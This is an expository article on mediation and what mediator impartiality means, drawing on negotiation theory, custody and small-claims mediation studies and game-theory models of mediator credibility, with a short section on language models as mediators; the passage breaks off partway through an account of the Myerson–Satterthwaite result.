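# Language models as impartial mediators

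## What mediation is and what it means for a mediator to be impartial

In mediation, a third party, the mediator, helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. Families use it in divorces, companies over broken contracts, and governments to end wars. The parties, or disputants, stay in charge throughout. They usually choose the mediator and decide what to discuss, and either can leave.

In negotiation, the disputants talk to each other without a third party. In arbitration, a third party hears both sides and then decides the dispute, usually with binding effect. A mediator is a third party who has no power to decide the dispute. According to guidance from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021), many legal systems do not let a mediator later sit as arbitrator or judge in the same dispute unless the parties agree. A disputant who expected the mediator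 to decide the dispute later would have good reason to hide the weak points of their case, which the mediator needs to hear about.

A mediator still has influence, because the mediator chooses who speaks first, which remarks to carry from one room to the other, which compromise to suggest and when to give up. Each of those choices can favour one side, whether a person or a computer program makes it.

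### A withheld payment and a bad review

Suppose a contractor finishes a job, but the client thinks the work is poor, withholds payment and posts a bad review. The contractor demands the money and the removal of the review, and the client refuses both.

Those demands are positions. Interests are the reasons behind them. For example, the contractor may have suppliers to pay, and the client may want to warn the next customer. The negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton, is based on this distinction, and *Six Guidelines for "Getting to Yes"*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, repeats the advice to look for interests instead of fighting over positions.

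The contractor and the client take opposing positions on both the payment and the review, but their priorities differ. Suppose each divides 100 points between the two issues. The contractor puts 70 on the payment and 30 on the review, and the client does the reverse. A party who wins an issue outright scores all the points they put on it, and a party who gets half of it scores half.

| Deal | Contractor | Client |
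|---|---|---|
| Client pays half the bill and half-softens the review | 50 | 50 |
| Client pays in full, review stays | 70 | 70 |
| Client pays nothing, review comes down | 30 | 30 |
| Client pays in full, review comes down | 100 | 0 |
| Client pays four-fifths of the bill, review stays | 56 | 76 |

If the two sides trade issues, so that the contractor gets the money and the client keeps the review, each side gets 70 points. Splitting both issues evenly looks fair but gives each side only 50. The extra 40 points in total are called joint gains, which the sides obtain by each giving way on what matters less to them.

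A dispute's integrative potential is how much room it leaves for such trades. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, measure it in an experiment with a similar quarrel over a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology. They subtract from one the cosine similarity of the two sides' points, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. For the contractor and the client, the result is 1 − (70 × 30 + 30 × 70) / (70² + 30²), or about 0.28. It would be 0 if both had divided their points identically, and one side could then gain only what the other lost. If each had cared about a single, different issue, both could have everything they wanted, and the result would be 1.

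Whether someone accepts a deal depends on what they can expect without one, which negotiators call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. Suppose the contractor has an 80 percent chance of winning the full bill in court, the review stays up whatever the judge decides about the money, and the fees, time and worry of a lawsuit take 20 points from each side. The contractor's alternative is then worth 0.8 × 70 − 20 = 36 points. The client keeps the review, worth 70, and has a one-in-five chance of keeping the money, worth 6 on average, so the client's alternative is worth 70 + 6 − 20 = 56. The client will therefore reject the even split, worth 50, and go to court, but both sides would do better with the trade, which is worth 70 to each.

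Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, calls the range of deals that both sides prefer to their alternatives the zone of possible agreement, and corrects some common misreadings. Every party has a BATNA, because refusing a deal always leads to some outcome, however unpleasant. The two sides' alternatives may also depend on each other, as they do here, where both are the same lawsuit. Alternatives can also change during the talks, as when a judge's preliminary ruling alters what each side should accept. Neither side normally knows the other's figure, and each has a motive to exaggerate its own.

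### From intake to agreement or impasse

Procedure varies a good deal, since the parties can shape it as they like, but most mediations follow the course that UNCITRAL describes.

At intake, the parties appoint a mediator and agree on the fee, the timetable and the rules on confidentiality. The mediator discloses anything that could raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, such as past work for one of the parties. Each side usually writes a short paper describing the history of the dispute, the issues and what it hopes to get.

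The parties often meet next in a joint session, in person or on a call. The contractor hears why the client is angry, perhaps for the first time without interruption, and the client hears about the unpaid suppliers.

The mediator may then meet each party alone, in caucus, where the contractor might admit that the money matters far more than the review. A judge normally could not meet one side alone, but mediators routinely do, provided they tell the other party that the meeting is taking place. The parties may agree to let the mediator pass on the substance of what they say, but anything a party asks to keep confidential stays confidential. After both caucuses, the mediator may know both sets of priorities and be able to see the 70–70 trade, while each party still knows only its own priorities. A mediator who favored one side could use the same knowledge to steer the talks toward the least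 the other would accept.

Proposals can pass directly between the parties or through the mediator. A contractor who would never tell the client to keep the review can let the mediator raise the idea and see how the client responds. If the parties ask, the mediator may also recommend terms.

Mediation ends in a written settlement, which may cover only some of the issues, or in an impasse. A party can end the talks, and so can a mediator who thinks further effort is no longer justified. UNCITRAL advises that offers and admissions made in mediation should not count as evidence in a later lawsuit, so that parties are not penalized for having been frank.

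### Facilitative, evaluative and transformative mediators

A facilitative mediator runs the conversation and leaves the substance to the parties. The mediator asks questions, restates what each party has said so the other can understand it, and helps them list options.

An evaluative mediator does this and also gives an opinion on the merits. If the mediator says a court would probably award the contractor most of the bill, the client may see less to gain from going to court and accept terms that looked poor an hour earlier. Even if the opinion is accurate and honest, it shifts the bargaining in the contractor's favor.

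Transformative mediators aim to improve how the parties interact rather than to reach a deal. Bush and Pope (2002) argue in *Changing the Quality of Conflict Interaction* that the hardest part of conflict for people is how it makes them behave. They feel weak and unsure of themselves, they close up and turn hostile, and each reaction makes the other worse. The mediator looks for moments when a party can regain confidence and clarity ("empowerment") or become more open to the other person ("recognition"). In the paper's composite case, a brother and sister fighting over the family business come to see each other without contempt, though they still disagree about how to run it. Under this theory, the mediation has succeeded whether or not they reach an agreement. The United States Postal Service adopted the model for its workplace disputes.

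Many practitioners mix these approaches, and *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* argues that the labels rest on false assumptions and mislead parties about what to expect. The labels are still useful for describing mediation programs. A program that only summarises and asks questions has fewer ways to favour one side than one that predicts the verdict.

### Four things that "impartial" can mean

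Mediators use their professional terms loosely. Hussein (2025), in *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution?*, finds that the word "neutrality" covers freedom from bias, equal treatment and the absence of a personal stake, and calls the term nebulous. Izumi, in *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality*, reaches a similar view from the psychology of unconscious bias. The profession's terms cover at least four separate requirements.

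In one sense, an impartial mediator is one who has no stake in the result. UNCITRAL asks that mediators have no professional, financial or other interest in the dispute or its outcome. A contractor's brother-in-law would not meet this standard in the contractor's dispute, and neither would a mediator who hopes for repeat business from one side. A fuller version, better called "neutrality", also rules out preferring that one party gain, even if the mediator would not profit either way.

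Impartiality can also mean equal treatment during the process: the mediator treats the parties alike except where relevant facts differ. The parties need not get equal time. UNCITRAL states explicitly that fair treatment is not the same as equal treatment, since one party may need more of the mediator's time. An angry or confused client, for example, may need a longer caucus. But the mediator may not question one side's story and accept the other's without question when the evidence for both is equally weak.

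People also expect an outcome that does not favor one side, but there is more than one way to measure this. The 70–70 trade is even in raw points but lopsided compared with going to court, because the contractor gains 34 points and the client only 14. If the client pays four-fifths of the bill and keeps the review up, the contractor scores 56 and the client 76, but each ends up 20 points better off than in court. Either deal could be called balanced. Each person's points reflect only their own priorities, so 70 points for the contractor is not the same amount of satisfaction as 70 for the client. An uneven settlement alone is therefore weak evidence that the mediator favored one side. It is stronger evidence if the advantage shifts when an auditor changes only the parties' names or order.

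Lastly, both parties should see the mediator as fair. In the United States, *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* define impartiality as freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice, and include a separate instruction to avoid conduct that merely looks partial. *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session* (2019) surveyed parties and mediators from 35 sessions at community mediation centres. Most parties judged their mediator neutral, but the mediators rated themselves higher still, which suggests that a mediator's own account of being neutral is a poor substitute for asking the parties. Parties who thought that the mediator treated both sides equally, and explained what he or she was doing, also tended to rate the mediator as more neutral. That is a correlation in a small sample, and a party who already likes the mediator may well rate everything generously.

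### The tenant who wanted blue walls

A case in Stulberg's *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (2012) shows how a mediator can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A landlord wants to evict a tenant who has not paid rent for two months. The tenant says the landlord promised to paint the walls dark blue but painted them white. In most American jurisdictions that is not a defence, so a judge would rule for the landlord.

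A mediator could still help them find a bargain. The tenant might paint the flat as she likes, in return for letting the landlord repaint it at her expense six months before the lease ends, and the landlord might then forgive the arrears. Stulberg imagines a mediator who never explores such a bargain, but tells the tenant that she has no legal case and must be ready to pay, and starts work on a payment schedule.

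This mediator treats people equally, but she is not neutral, because she wants the parties to do what the law requires. She would say the same to any tenant with the same complaint, and if the tenant had withheld rent because there was no heat or hot water, she would press the landlord just as hard. She has no financial stake in the result. Still, the tenant feels bullied and is unlikely to call her fair. Swapping the parties' names would not reveal her preference, because it lies in the rule she applies to everyone.

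Stulberg concludes that impartiality is too weak a standard, since a mediator can apply a bad rule consistently, and regrets that the Model Standards require nothing more. One obvious reply is that a tenant who does not know she would lose in court cannot judge what a settlement is worth to her, and a mediator who keeps quiet leaves her to bargain without that knowledge. The Model Standards offer a middle course, which is to make parties aware, where appropriate, that they may need outside professional advice. That seems right, but a mediator can also tell a party what a court would probably do and still leave the choice to her, as long as the mediator does not insist that the settlement match the court's answer.

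### Where a language model comes in

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. They then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Whoever uses it as a mediator adds written instructions, called a prompt, and software that controls whose messages it receives, in what order, and whether notes from one party's caucus are included when it writes to the other. Bias toward one party can enter at any of these points. The program collects no fee, but the company that runs it may well have a stake in the outcome, for example if it is an online marketplace that earns more from sellers than from buyers.

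Such a system could do three different jobs. One is to talk disputants through a conflict, as a human mediator does. Hale and Gratch tested this with their refund dispute, giving the model and human volunteers the same basic guidance on when to step in. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) examined whether models can calm hostile arguments online. Hale and Gratch instructed the model to act "neutral", which doesn't specify which of the four requirements it should meet when they conflict.

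A model could also read what dozens or thousands of people think about a public question and draft a statement that most of them might endorse. The group may not have two sides to treat alike, and the danger is that the draft reflects the majority's views and leaves out everyone else's.

The remaining job is mediating between software agents, programs that buy, sell or negotiate on behalf of people or companies. The agents can hand over their private information instantly, and their owners may never read the exchange. Perceived fairness matters little unless somebody inspects the record, so impartiality has to be judged almost entirely by the mediator's stake in the outcome, how it treats each agent, and the resulting deals.

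## What research on human mediators says about success

Most researchers who study mediators measure success by counting settlements, because settlements are easy to observe and courts that pay for mediation usually want fewer trials. But they don't all count the same thing. Wissler (2017) reviewed 47 studies for the American Bar Association in *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*. In those studies, some researchers counted only full settlements, some included partial ones, and some combined settlement with the parties' opinions of the agreement. Some counted only settlements reached by the end of the session, while others included later ones.

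The count also doesn't measure the quality of a deal. In the dispute between the contractor and the client, the 70–70 trade counts as one settlement, and so does an even split, even if the client would have done better in court and accepts only because the mediator wore them down. When no deal would leave both sides better off than their alternatives, an impasse is the right result, but it still lowers the mediator's settlement rate.

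Some researchers therefore also ask how far an agreement met both sides' goals, which is a rough measure of joint gains. They check court files to see whether a party came back to enforce the terms. They ask the parties whether the process satisfied them and, months later, whether the two sides can talk to each other. Too few studies make these checks. Fewer than half of the studies in Wissler's review covered what disputants thought of the mediator, the process or the outcome, and only a few covered whether the agreement lasted.

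### Why it is hard to tell what the mediator caused

People who volunteer for mediation are probably more willing to compromise than people who refuse it, and many of them would have settled anyway. If 70 percent of those who volunteer settle and 50 percent of those who refuse do, the mediator may have caused all of the difference or none of it. Randomly assigning people to mediation solves this problem because the two groups then differ only by chance.

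A similar problem arises inside the session, since mediators choose what to do based on what they see. Wall and Dunne (2012), in *Mediation Research*, organized a decade of studies around a "cybernetic" model, which treats mediation as a loop of action and feedback. In one study of community disputes in Wissler's review, settlement was less likely when mediators pressed harder for it. The researchers attributed this to stubborn parties, who made the mediators press harder and also prevented a deal. Random assignment is much harder to use here because, as Wissler points out, a mediator can hardly follow a fixed script whatever the parties say and still conduct a meaningful mediation.

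Researchers also struggle to get access to mediations. *Compromise, coercion, and delay* notes that confidentiality makes reliable data hard to obtain in disputes over children's medical treatment. In *Workplace Mediation*, Bollen and Euwema (2013) found that few researchers studying workplace disputes had relied on observation. A practicing mediator objects in Wolters Kluwer's *More on Field-Based Mediation Research* that observers may change what happens in a mediation.

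### Custody cases assigned by coin toss

The strongest evidence that mediation itself can change people's lives comes from a study at a Virginia court in the 1980s. The psychologist Robert Emery and his students recruited families who had asked for a contested custody hearing, and tossed a coin to decide whether each family would try mediation or continue with the legal case. Emery (2012) reports in *Child Custody Mediation* that 35 families were in the mediation group and 36 in the litigation group. Most were poor, and they came from roughly the most contentious tenth of cases. A man and a woman mediated together, usually in about three two-hour sessions that covered only custody, visits and child support.

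The two groups ended up with similar terms. Mothers received primary custody in most cases, and the groups did not differ in child support or in the number of days the children spent with each parent. Joint legal custody, which gives both parents a say in major decisions, was more common after mediation but still unusual.

Twelve years later, Emery (2001), in *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation*, followed up 52 parents from the mediation group and 48 from the litigation group. Among parents who did not live with their children, 30 percent of those who had mediated saw them at least weekly, compared with 9 percent of those who had litigated. Fifteen percent of those who had mediated had seen their children once or not at all in the past year, compared with 39 percent of those who had litigated. *Renegotiating Family Relationships* (Emery, 2012) reports a wider gap in weekly phone calls,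 54 percent against 13 percent. The extra contact did not bring more conflict between the parents.

Parents who mediated also changed their agreements more often, an average of 1.4 times compared with 0.3 for those who didn't mediate. A court that measured success by how rarely people reopened a case would count that against mediation. Emery takes it as a sign of flexibility, and one or two changes over twelve years of a child's life seem healthy.

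Mediation did not improve every outcome. Emery found no difference in the mental health of parents or children. The children's results significantly favored mediation only after he excluded a few families with four or more changes in their arrangements. That result deserves little weight unless he had planned the exclusion in advance.

The sample is also small, with roughly 25 families in each group, so 30 percent against 9 percent means about seven or eight families against two. Emery was testing a method he had designed himself, and he lists the mediators' enthusiasm among the possible reasons for its success. He warns that some courts use the name "mediation" for an hour with an untrained worker, and his trial provides no evidence that this would work.

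A newer trial covered cases that many people would keep out of mediation. In *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution*, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2021) studied separating parents who reported high levels of violence. They assigned 67 cases to ordinary litigation, 65 to video mediation and 64 to "shuttle" mediation, in which the parents stay apart and the mediator moves between them. Parents felt safer in mediation than in litigation and were more satisfied with the process, and the litigated cases took three times as long to resolve. Shack (2021) reports in *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence* that parents preferred shuttle mediation to video.

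### Why being heard matters

Since the terms in Emery's trial were so similar, something about the process must have made the difference. One of his explanations is that the parents had a voice. He asked each parent how much they felt they had won. In the litigation group, the more one parent felt like a winner, the less the other did (a correlation of −0.47). In the mediation group, the parents' ratings tended to rise together (+0.33).

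This fits a large body of work on procedural justice. People judge a decision partly by the process behind it, and they accept an unwelcome result more readily if they had a chance to speak and the person in charge treated them fairly. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker began testing this in the 1970s with simulated trials. Participants tended to prefer procedures that let the disputants control how they presented their case.

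One possible reason is that people want a chance to change the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether this was the only reason. They gave students a task with a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterward, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented too late thought it fairer than did those who could not comment.

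That finding is a reason for caution about judging mediators by satisfaction surveys. A mediator who listens warmly may persuade people to accept a poor deal, and they may still be grateful to the mediator.

An average across both sides can also hide that mediation mainly benefited one of them. In Emery's families, fathers remained much more satisfied if they had mediated, but *Child custody mediation and litigation* reports few differences among mothers.

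### Which disputes are easier to mediate

Wall and Dunne conclude that the type of conflict, the country, its culture and its mediation institutions all affect how mediation proceeds. There is less evidence about particular features of a dispute than one might expect.

Emery describes an Australian study of divorcing couples that measured both anger and how far each partner had accepted the end of the marriage. Couples who differed more in acceptance were less likely to reach an agreement, even after the researchers adjusted for anger. These couples also did less problem-solving in the mediation sessions.

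Emery saw something similar in Virginia. More than 40 percent of the men in the custody disputes he studied said they were going ahead with the divorce only because their wives wanted it, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the women. A father in that position can delay the divorce by rejecting every custody schedule. A better division of weekends won't resolve his objection, because he is really arguing about whether the marriage should end, and no compromise is possible on that. Such disputes have less room for trades than the list of issues suggests.

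Emery thinks timing explains much of his result, because mediation reached families just as they were working out how to live apart. That is plausible, but he did not vary the timing. In studies of war, the political scientist William Zartman argued that talks succeed when both sides are stuck in a stalemate that hurts them. Critics reply that such a moment is hard to identify until the talks have succeeded.

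Emery himself thinks some parties need a lawyer and a court, especially where there is serious violence or very unequal bargaining power. The trial with violent families does not really contradict him, because a separate room can make a frightened parent safer without strengthening that parent's bargaining position.

### What mediators do, and whether it helps

Lorig Charkoudian led two unusually detailed studies for the Maryland courts, one of custody mediation and one of small-claims mediation. Trained observers sat in on sessions and sorted what the mediator said into categories, such as asking for a solution, offering an opinion or naming a feeling. The researchers surveyed the parties before the session, after it and again some months later, and checked court records at twelve months. The custody study, reported in the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody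 Mediation*, covered 135 cases and 270 participants. The small-claims study, the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), covered 116 cases, about half of which reached agreement.

Charkoudian adjusted for the parties' attitudes and behavior and for signs of escalation, such as a past call to the police. But nobody assigned mediator behaviors at random, and with so many behaviors and outcomes, some results will look significant by chance, so it helps to compare them with the wider literature. The table counts the findings in Wissler's review, using the same method as a tally published by the Supreme Court of Ohio. A study can appear more than once in the same row if its results differed.

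| What the mediator does | Settlement and related results: worse / no effect / better | Parties' views and relationship: worse / no effect / better |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the parties for solutions | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 2 |
| Attends to emotions and relationships | 2 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 8 |
| Builds trust, shows empathy | 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 2 |
| Holds caucuses during mediation | 1 / 7 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 2 |
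| Recommends, suggests or evaluates | 2 / 21 / 19 | 8 / 12 / 7 |
| Presses or directs | 5 / 14 / 11 | 6 / 6 / 1 |

The counts give a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one. Many of the "no effect" results may come from samples too small to detect an effect.

Asking the parties for their own solutions has the most consistent record, though few researchers have tested it. In both Maryland studies, it was the only behavior associated with more agreements. In the small claims study, parties whose mediators did this more were also less likely to return to court within a year to enforce the terms. The custody study showed no lasting effect.

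In the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016), cases were less likely to end in agreement when mediators spent more of their time reflecting back what parents felt and cared about. Yet reflecting was the only behavior that went with a better relationship six months later, when parents said they were more able to raise concerns with each other and work as a team. A court that ranked its mediators by settlement rate would have discouraged this behavior, even though it seemed to help parents in the long run. When mediators combined reflecting with asking for solutions, the overall link with agreement was positive.

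Reflecting had no lasting effect in small claims. Only 23 percent of the small-claims participants had a personal relationship with the other side, whereas most parents in a custody case will deal with each other for years. Trying to suppress hostility differs from listening to feelings. Wissler's review has only a few findings on it, split evenly between more settlement, less settlement and no effect.

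Results on caucuses depend heavily on the setting. Caucuses generally raised settlement rates in disputes between unions and employers but not elsewhere. Maryland parents who spent more of the session in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and did not take sides, but they also left feeling more hopeless and less able to work with the other parent. In small claims, people who spent more time in caucus were more likely to feel pressured, less satisfied and more likely to return to court for enforcement. Caucuses took up only 8 percent of the average small-claims session, so these results depend on the minority of mediators who used them heavily.

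The parents' good opinion of the mediator is weak evidence that the mediator was impartial, since neither parent could hear what the mediator told the other. But parents in the violent families in the shuttle trial never had to share a room, and they felt safer than parents who went to court. For parents who are afraid of each other, feeling safe probably matters more than learning to cooperate.

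The purpose of a private meeting also matters. In the research Wissler reviewed, meetings before mediation were associated with more settlement when the mediator used them to build trust, but had no effect or did harm when the mediator used them to sell a proposal.

Mediators' evaluations and recommendations are often associated with more settlements and seldom with fewer, but parties' reactions to them are mixed. In the Maryland custody cases, whether mediators shared their views had no measurable effect. In small claims cases, parties whose mediators offered more opinions and solutions were less satisfied with the outcome months later and less likely to say it was working. Lawyers seem to mind evaluation less, and they liked it in one form of early case evaluation.

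Pressing is the riskiest choice. It often succeeds in labor disputes, where the negotiators may expect it. In two overlapping studies of civil lawsuits, mediators who pressed settled more cases than those who stayed neutral about the merits, but fewer than those who gave a balanced evaluation. Mediators who pressed did best when they told the parties at the start that they would. Parties hardly ever liked a mediator more for pressing, and the only favorable result in the table comes from a simulated quarrel between roommates. In the Maryland custody cases, parents whose mediators were more directive, which included arguing for one parent's ideas, filed more hostile motions in the following year.

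In both Maryland studies, people who reached an agreement felt better that day, but Charkoudian found that agreement had no significant effect on any of the long-term measures. The small-claims report still recommends mediation partly on the grounds that agreements reduce returns to court, a claim its own long-term analysis does not support.

### Agreements that end wars for a while

A powerful government mediating a war can press the parties much harder than a court mediator, because it can offer aid or threaten to withdraw it. One study in Wissler's review found that directive mediators had more success in international disputes than mediators who mainly carried messages or managed the talks. The researchers counted ceasefires and partial settlements as success, so the finding doesn't show how long the peace lasted.

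In *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011), the political scientist Kyle Beardsley found that mediation makes a crisis more likely to end in agreement and lowers the risk of renewed fighting for a time, but that the peace is more fragile in the long run. One explanation is that the parties sign because of what the mediator offers or threatens. When the mediator loses interest, the terms may no longer match what each side could gain by fighting. A government may also agree to talks mainly to buy time.

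The main objection is that mediators tend to get the hard cases. If a conflict is hard enough to need outside help, any agreement that ends it may be more likely to break down, just as patients in intensive care die more often than patients at home. Beardsley adjusted for differences between conflicts, but researchers can adjust only for what has been recorded, and a government's private willingness to compromise rarely is. There is also a moral objection to treating a temporary peace as a failure, because even a few years without fighting can save many lives.

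Still, the pattern resembles the one in the Maryland custody cases, where parents with directive mediators were more likely to return to court. Neither result proves that pressure caused the later problems, but together they are a good reason to check on an agreement after the mediator leaves. Scholars of war have mostly studied whether the fighting stops. Duursma (2014), in *A current literature review of international mediation*, notes that they have paid little attention to "positive peace", which means repaired relations rather than just the absence of violence.

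### What a mediator has to do well

On this evidence, a person or a language model that takes on the job should be able to:

- find out what each party really wants, including things that nobody has put on the agenda, such as saving the marriage;
- ask the parties for their own solutions before suggesting any;
- show each party that the mediator has understood them, and help the other party understand them too;
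- judge when people should talk face to face and when they need to be apart;
- give an honest view of the alternatives without using it to force a deal, and accept an impasse when no deal would leave both sides better off;
- help write terms that the parties will still keep, or can change together, when the mediator is no longer there.

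## Whether a mediator must be neutral to be believed

Most mediators at some point warn one side that the other will not give way. The warning can settle a dispute if the listener believes it, but a sensible listener will ask why the mediator is giving it. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that the parties may not believe a mediator who has no preference between them and simply wants them to settle, though people usually assume that a neutral mediator is the easiest to believe.

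### A claimant who can ask for 50 or 80

Suppose a claimant can settle for 50 or insist on 80. The respondent is equally likely to be soft or tough. Either type would pay 50, but if the claimant insists on 80, a soft respondent pays and a tough one goes to court, which leaves the claimant with 30 after costs. Insisting is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 on average, so the claimant insists, and half of such cases reach court.

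Now suppose there is a mediator whose impression of the respondent is right nine times in ten. If the claimant believes the mediator and hears "tough", insisting is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 35, so the claimant takes the 50. If the claimant hears "soft", insisting is worth 75. With an honest mediator, 5 percent of cases would reach court instead of 50 percent, and the claimant would average 62.5.

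But a mediator who cares only about settling has a reason to lie. When the respondent seems soft, saying so leads the claimant to insist, with a one-in-ten risk of court. Saying "tough" removes that risk. The mediator therefore says "tough" every time, the claimant realizes that the word carries no information, and half the cases go to court again. (A mediator who was certain that the respondent was soft could say so without any risk, and would have no reason either to lie or to be honest. A slight doubt is enough to make lying attractive.)

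A mediator who shares the claimant's interests prefers to tell the truth, because calling an apparently soft respondent tough would reduce the claimant's gain by 25 on average. The claimant can therefore believe a warning that a respondent is tough. The mediator need not be completely partisan. One who counts each court case as a loss of 50 only has to put a weight of more than 0.2 on each unit the claimant gains. No respondent does worse than without a mediator, because the claimant would have insisted on 80 anyway.

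Kydd's own model lets the first side choose how much to concede and gives the mediator much less reliable information. With the values he uses for illustration, that information is right 60 percent of the time. If the mediator truthfully reports that the opponent seems soft, the risk of war rises from about 3 percent to 20 percent, so a slight bias toward the side it advises is no longer enough. By his formulas, to be believed, the mediator must care between 0.78 and about 1.38 times as much about the disputed issue as that side does. Above the upper limit, the mediator would urge the side to stand firm when the side itself would rather compromise.

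Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Argentina knew that Haig sympathized with Britain, and its leader did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks, and Russian officials told Serbia's leader to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Serbia believed the warning because Russia was on its side and had no reason to exaggerate. He also cites a rival account, in which Russia's interests no longer matched Serbia's and the invasion threat mattered little.

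He adds that good mediators are rare because the ideal one favors the side receiving the warning but knows a lot about the other side. Haig's long association with the British meant he knew them well, but it also gave the Argentines reason to distrust him.

### Wanting a deal is what makes the mediator hard to believe

Kydd's "unbiased" mediator is neutral about who gains but wants the parties to settle, which makes the mediator hard to believe. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, point out that a mediator who knew the facts and did not even care about peace could be believed. A court that ranks its mediators by settlement rate therefore gives them a motive to exaggerate and disputants a reason to discount what they say.

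An impartial mediator might still be believed if it has a reputation to protect. In the 50-or-80 example, lying about an apparently soft respondent avoids a 10 percent risk of court, but losing all credibility would raise the risk in each later case from 5 to 50 percent. If the next claimant is sure to learn of the lie, the mediator already does better by being honest. If only one lie in a hundred comes to light, the mediator would need to expect about 23 more disputes before honesty became the better choice.

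This kind of lie is hard to detect. A claimant who hears "tough" and settles for 50 never learns whether the respondent would have paid 80. Someone with the mediator's whole record could notice a pattern, because an honest mediator in this example says "tough" about half the time and would say it twenty times in a row only about once in a million. But somebody would have to collect those warnings from confidential meetings, and a mediator who lied only occasionally would be much harder to catch.

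### Partisan mediators in real wars

Several scholars questioned whether mediators need to be impartial before Kydd did, among them the psychologists Peter Carnevale and Sharon Arad. Zartman and Saadia Touval argued that states mediate to protect their own interests, and that their power to reward and punish matters more than their neutrality. Isak Svensson also argues that biased mediators should help in civil wars because they will make sure the parties keep the terms that protect the side they favor, whereas a neutral outsider has trouble guaranteeing anyone's safety after a deal.

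Some evidence fits Kydd's predictions. He expects a biased mediator to win concessions mainly from the side it favors. Christopher Gelpi studied crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that the state challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally. Kydd concedes that many of these mediators were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats instead of information. Patrick Regan found that conflicts lasted longer after neutral interventions than after biased ones, but outsiders can intervene in many ways besides mediating.

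Burcu Savun's results suggest that a mediator's knowledge of the parties helps mediation succeed. According to Fey and Ramsay, she estimated that mediation succeeds 1.4 percent of the time when the mediator has no independent information about the parties, 6 percent when it has a little, and almost 40 percent when it has a lot. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels likewise argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that experienced diplomats who know the country and the combatants are more effective. But Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the warring states. Those ties also give the mediator interests to protect and the means to put pressure on the parties, so her figures can't separate the effect of information from the effects of interests and pressure.

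Beardsley doubts that many mediators have such information. He argues that few know more than the combatants' own intelligence services and are also willing to share what they know for another state's benefit. Robert Rauchhaus, who defines bias differently from Kydd, built a model in which an impartial mediator can sometimes be credible too.

Bias toward one side may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of mediation by international organizations in civil wars from 1975 to 2004, found that organizations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, concludes that the combined level of impartiality and interest affects success, but neither does alone. A mediator that is friendly with both sides can know them well, and each side can expect it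 to care what happens to them.

All of these studies concern states and armed groups, and the mediators were not randomly assigned. The studies show that biased mediators can succeed, but they are weak evidence that bias causes the success. They are even weaker evidence that bias would help in a custody case, where the mediator has no army, trade or aid to offer.

### When the mediator knows only what the parties say

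Kydd assumes the mediator has its own information, such as satellite pictures or conversations with third parties. An ordinary mediator learns most of what matters from the parties themselves, in caucus. In the 50-or-80 example, if the claimant believed the mediator and the mediator believed the respondent, every soft respondent would claim to be tough and save 30. Kydd acknowledges this problem but sets it aside.

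Fey and Ramsay prove that when each side's secret is how costly a fight would be for it, a mediator can't produce any outcome that the two sides could not have reached by talking directly. A side has a reason to lie to a mediator who would pass its secret on, and although it can safely tell the truth to one who wouldn't, the other side then learns nothing. The result holds whatever the mediator's preferences and however many private meetings take place, as long as either side can reject a deal and fight.

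They also reanalyzed 688 international disputes and found that merely carrying information between the sides had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They cite an experiment by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, in which 212 students played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Only mediators who could offer rewards and punishments improved the players' results or shortened the crisis. The experiment does not fit the theorem perfectly, because pairs with a mediator who could only pass messages still reached agreement more often than pairs without a mediator.

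A more general limit comes from Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who proved it in 1983 for a buyer and a seller. In a dispute, let *c* be the least the claimant would accept and *r* the most the respondent would pay. Each knows only their own figure, and the two figures come from independent, overlapping ranges. Write *U*(*c*′; *c*) for the claimant's average gain when the true figure is *c* and the claimant reports *c*′. An ideal procedure would meet four conditions:

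- The parties settle whenever *r* > *c*, and never when *r* < *c*.
- Honesty pays: *U*(*c*; *c*) ≥ *U*(*c*′; *c*) for every false report *c*′, and the same holds for the respondent.
- Taking part is voluntary: *U*(*c*; *c*) ≥ 0, and the same holds for the respondent.
- The claimant receives exactly what the respondent pays, with no money from outside.

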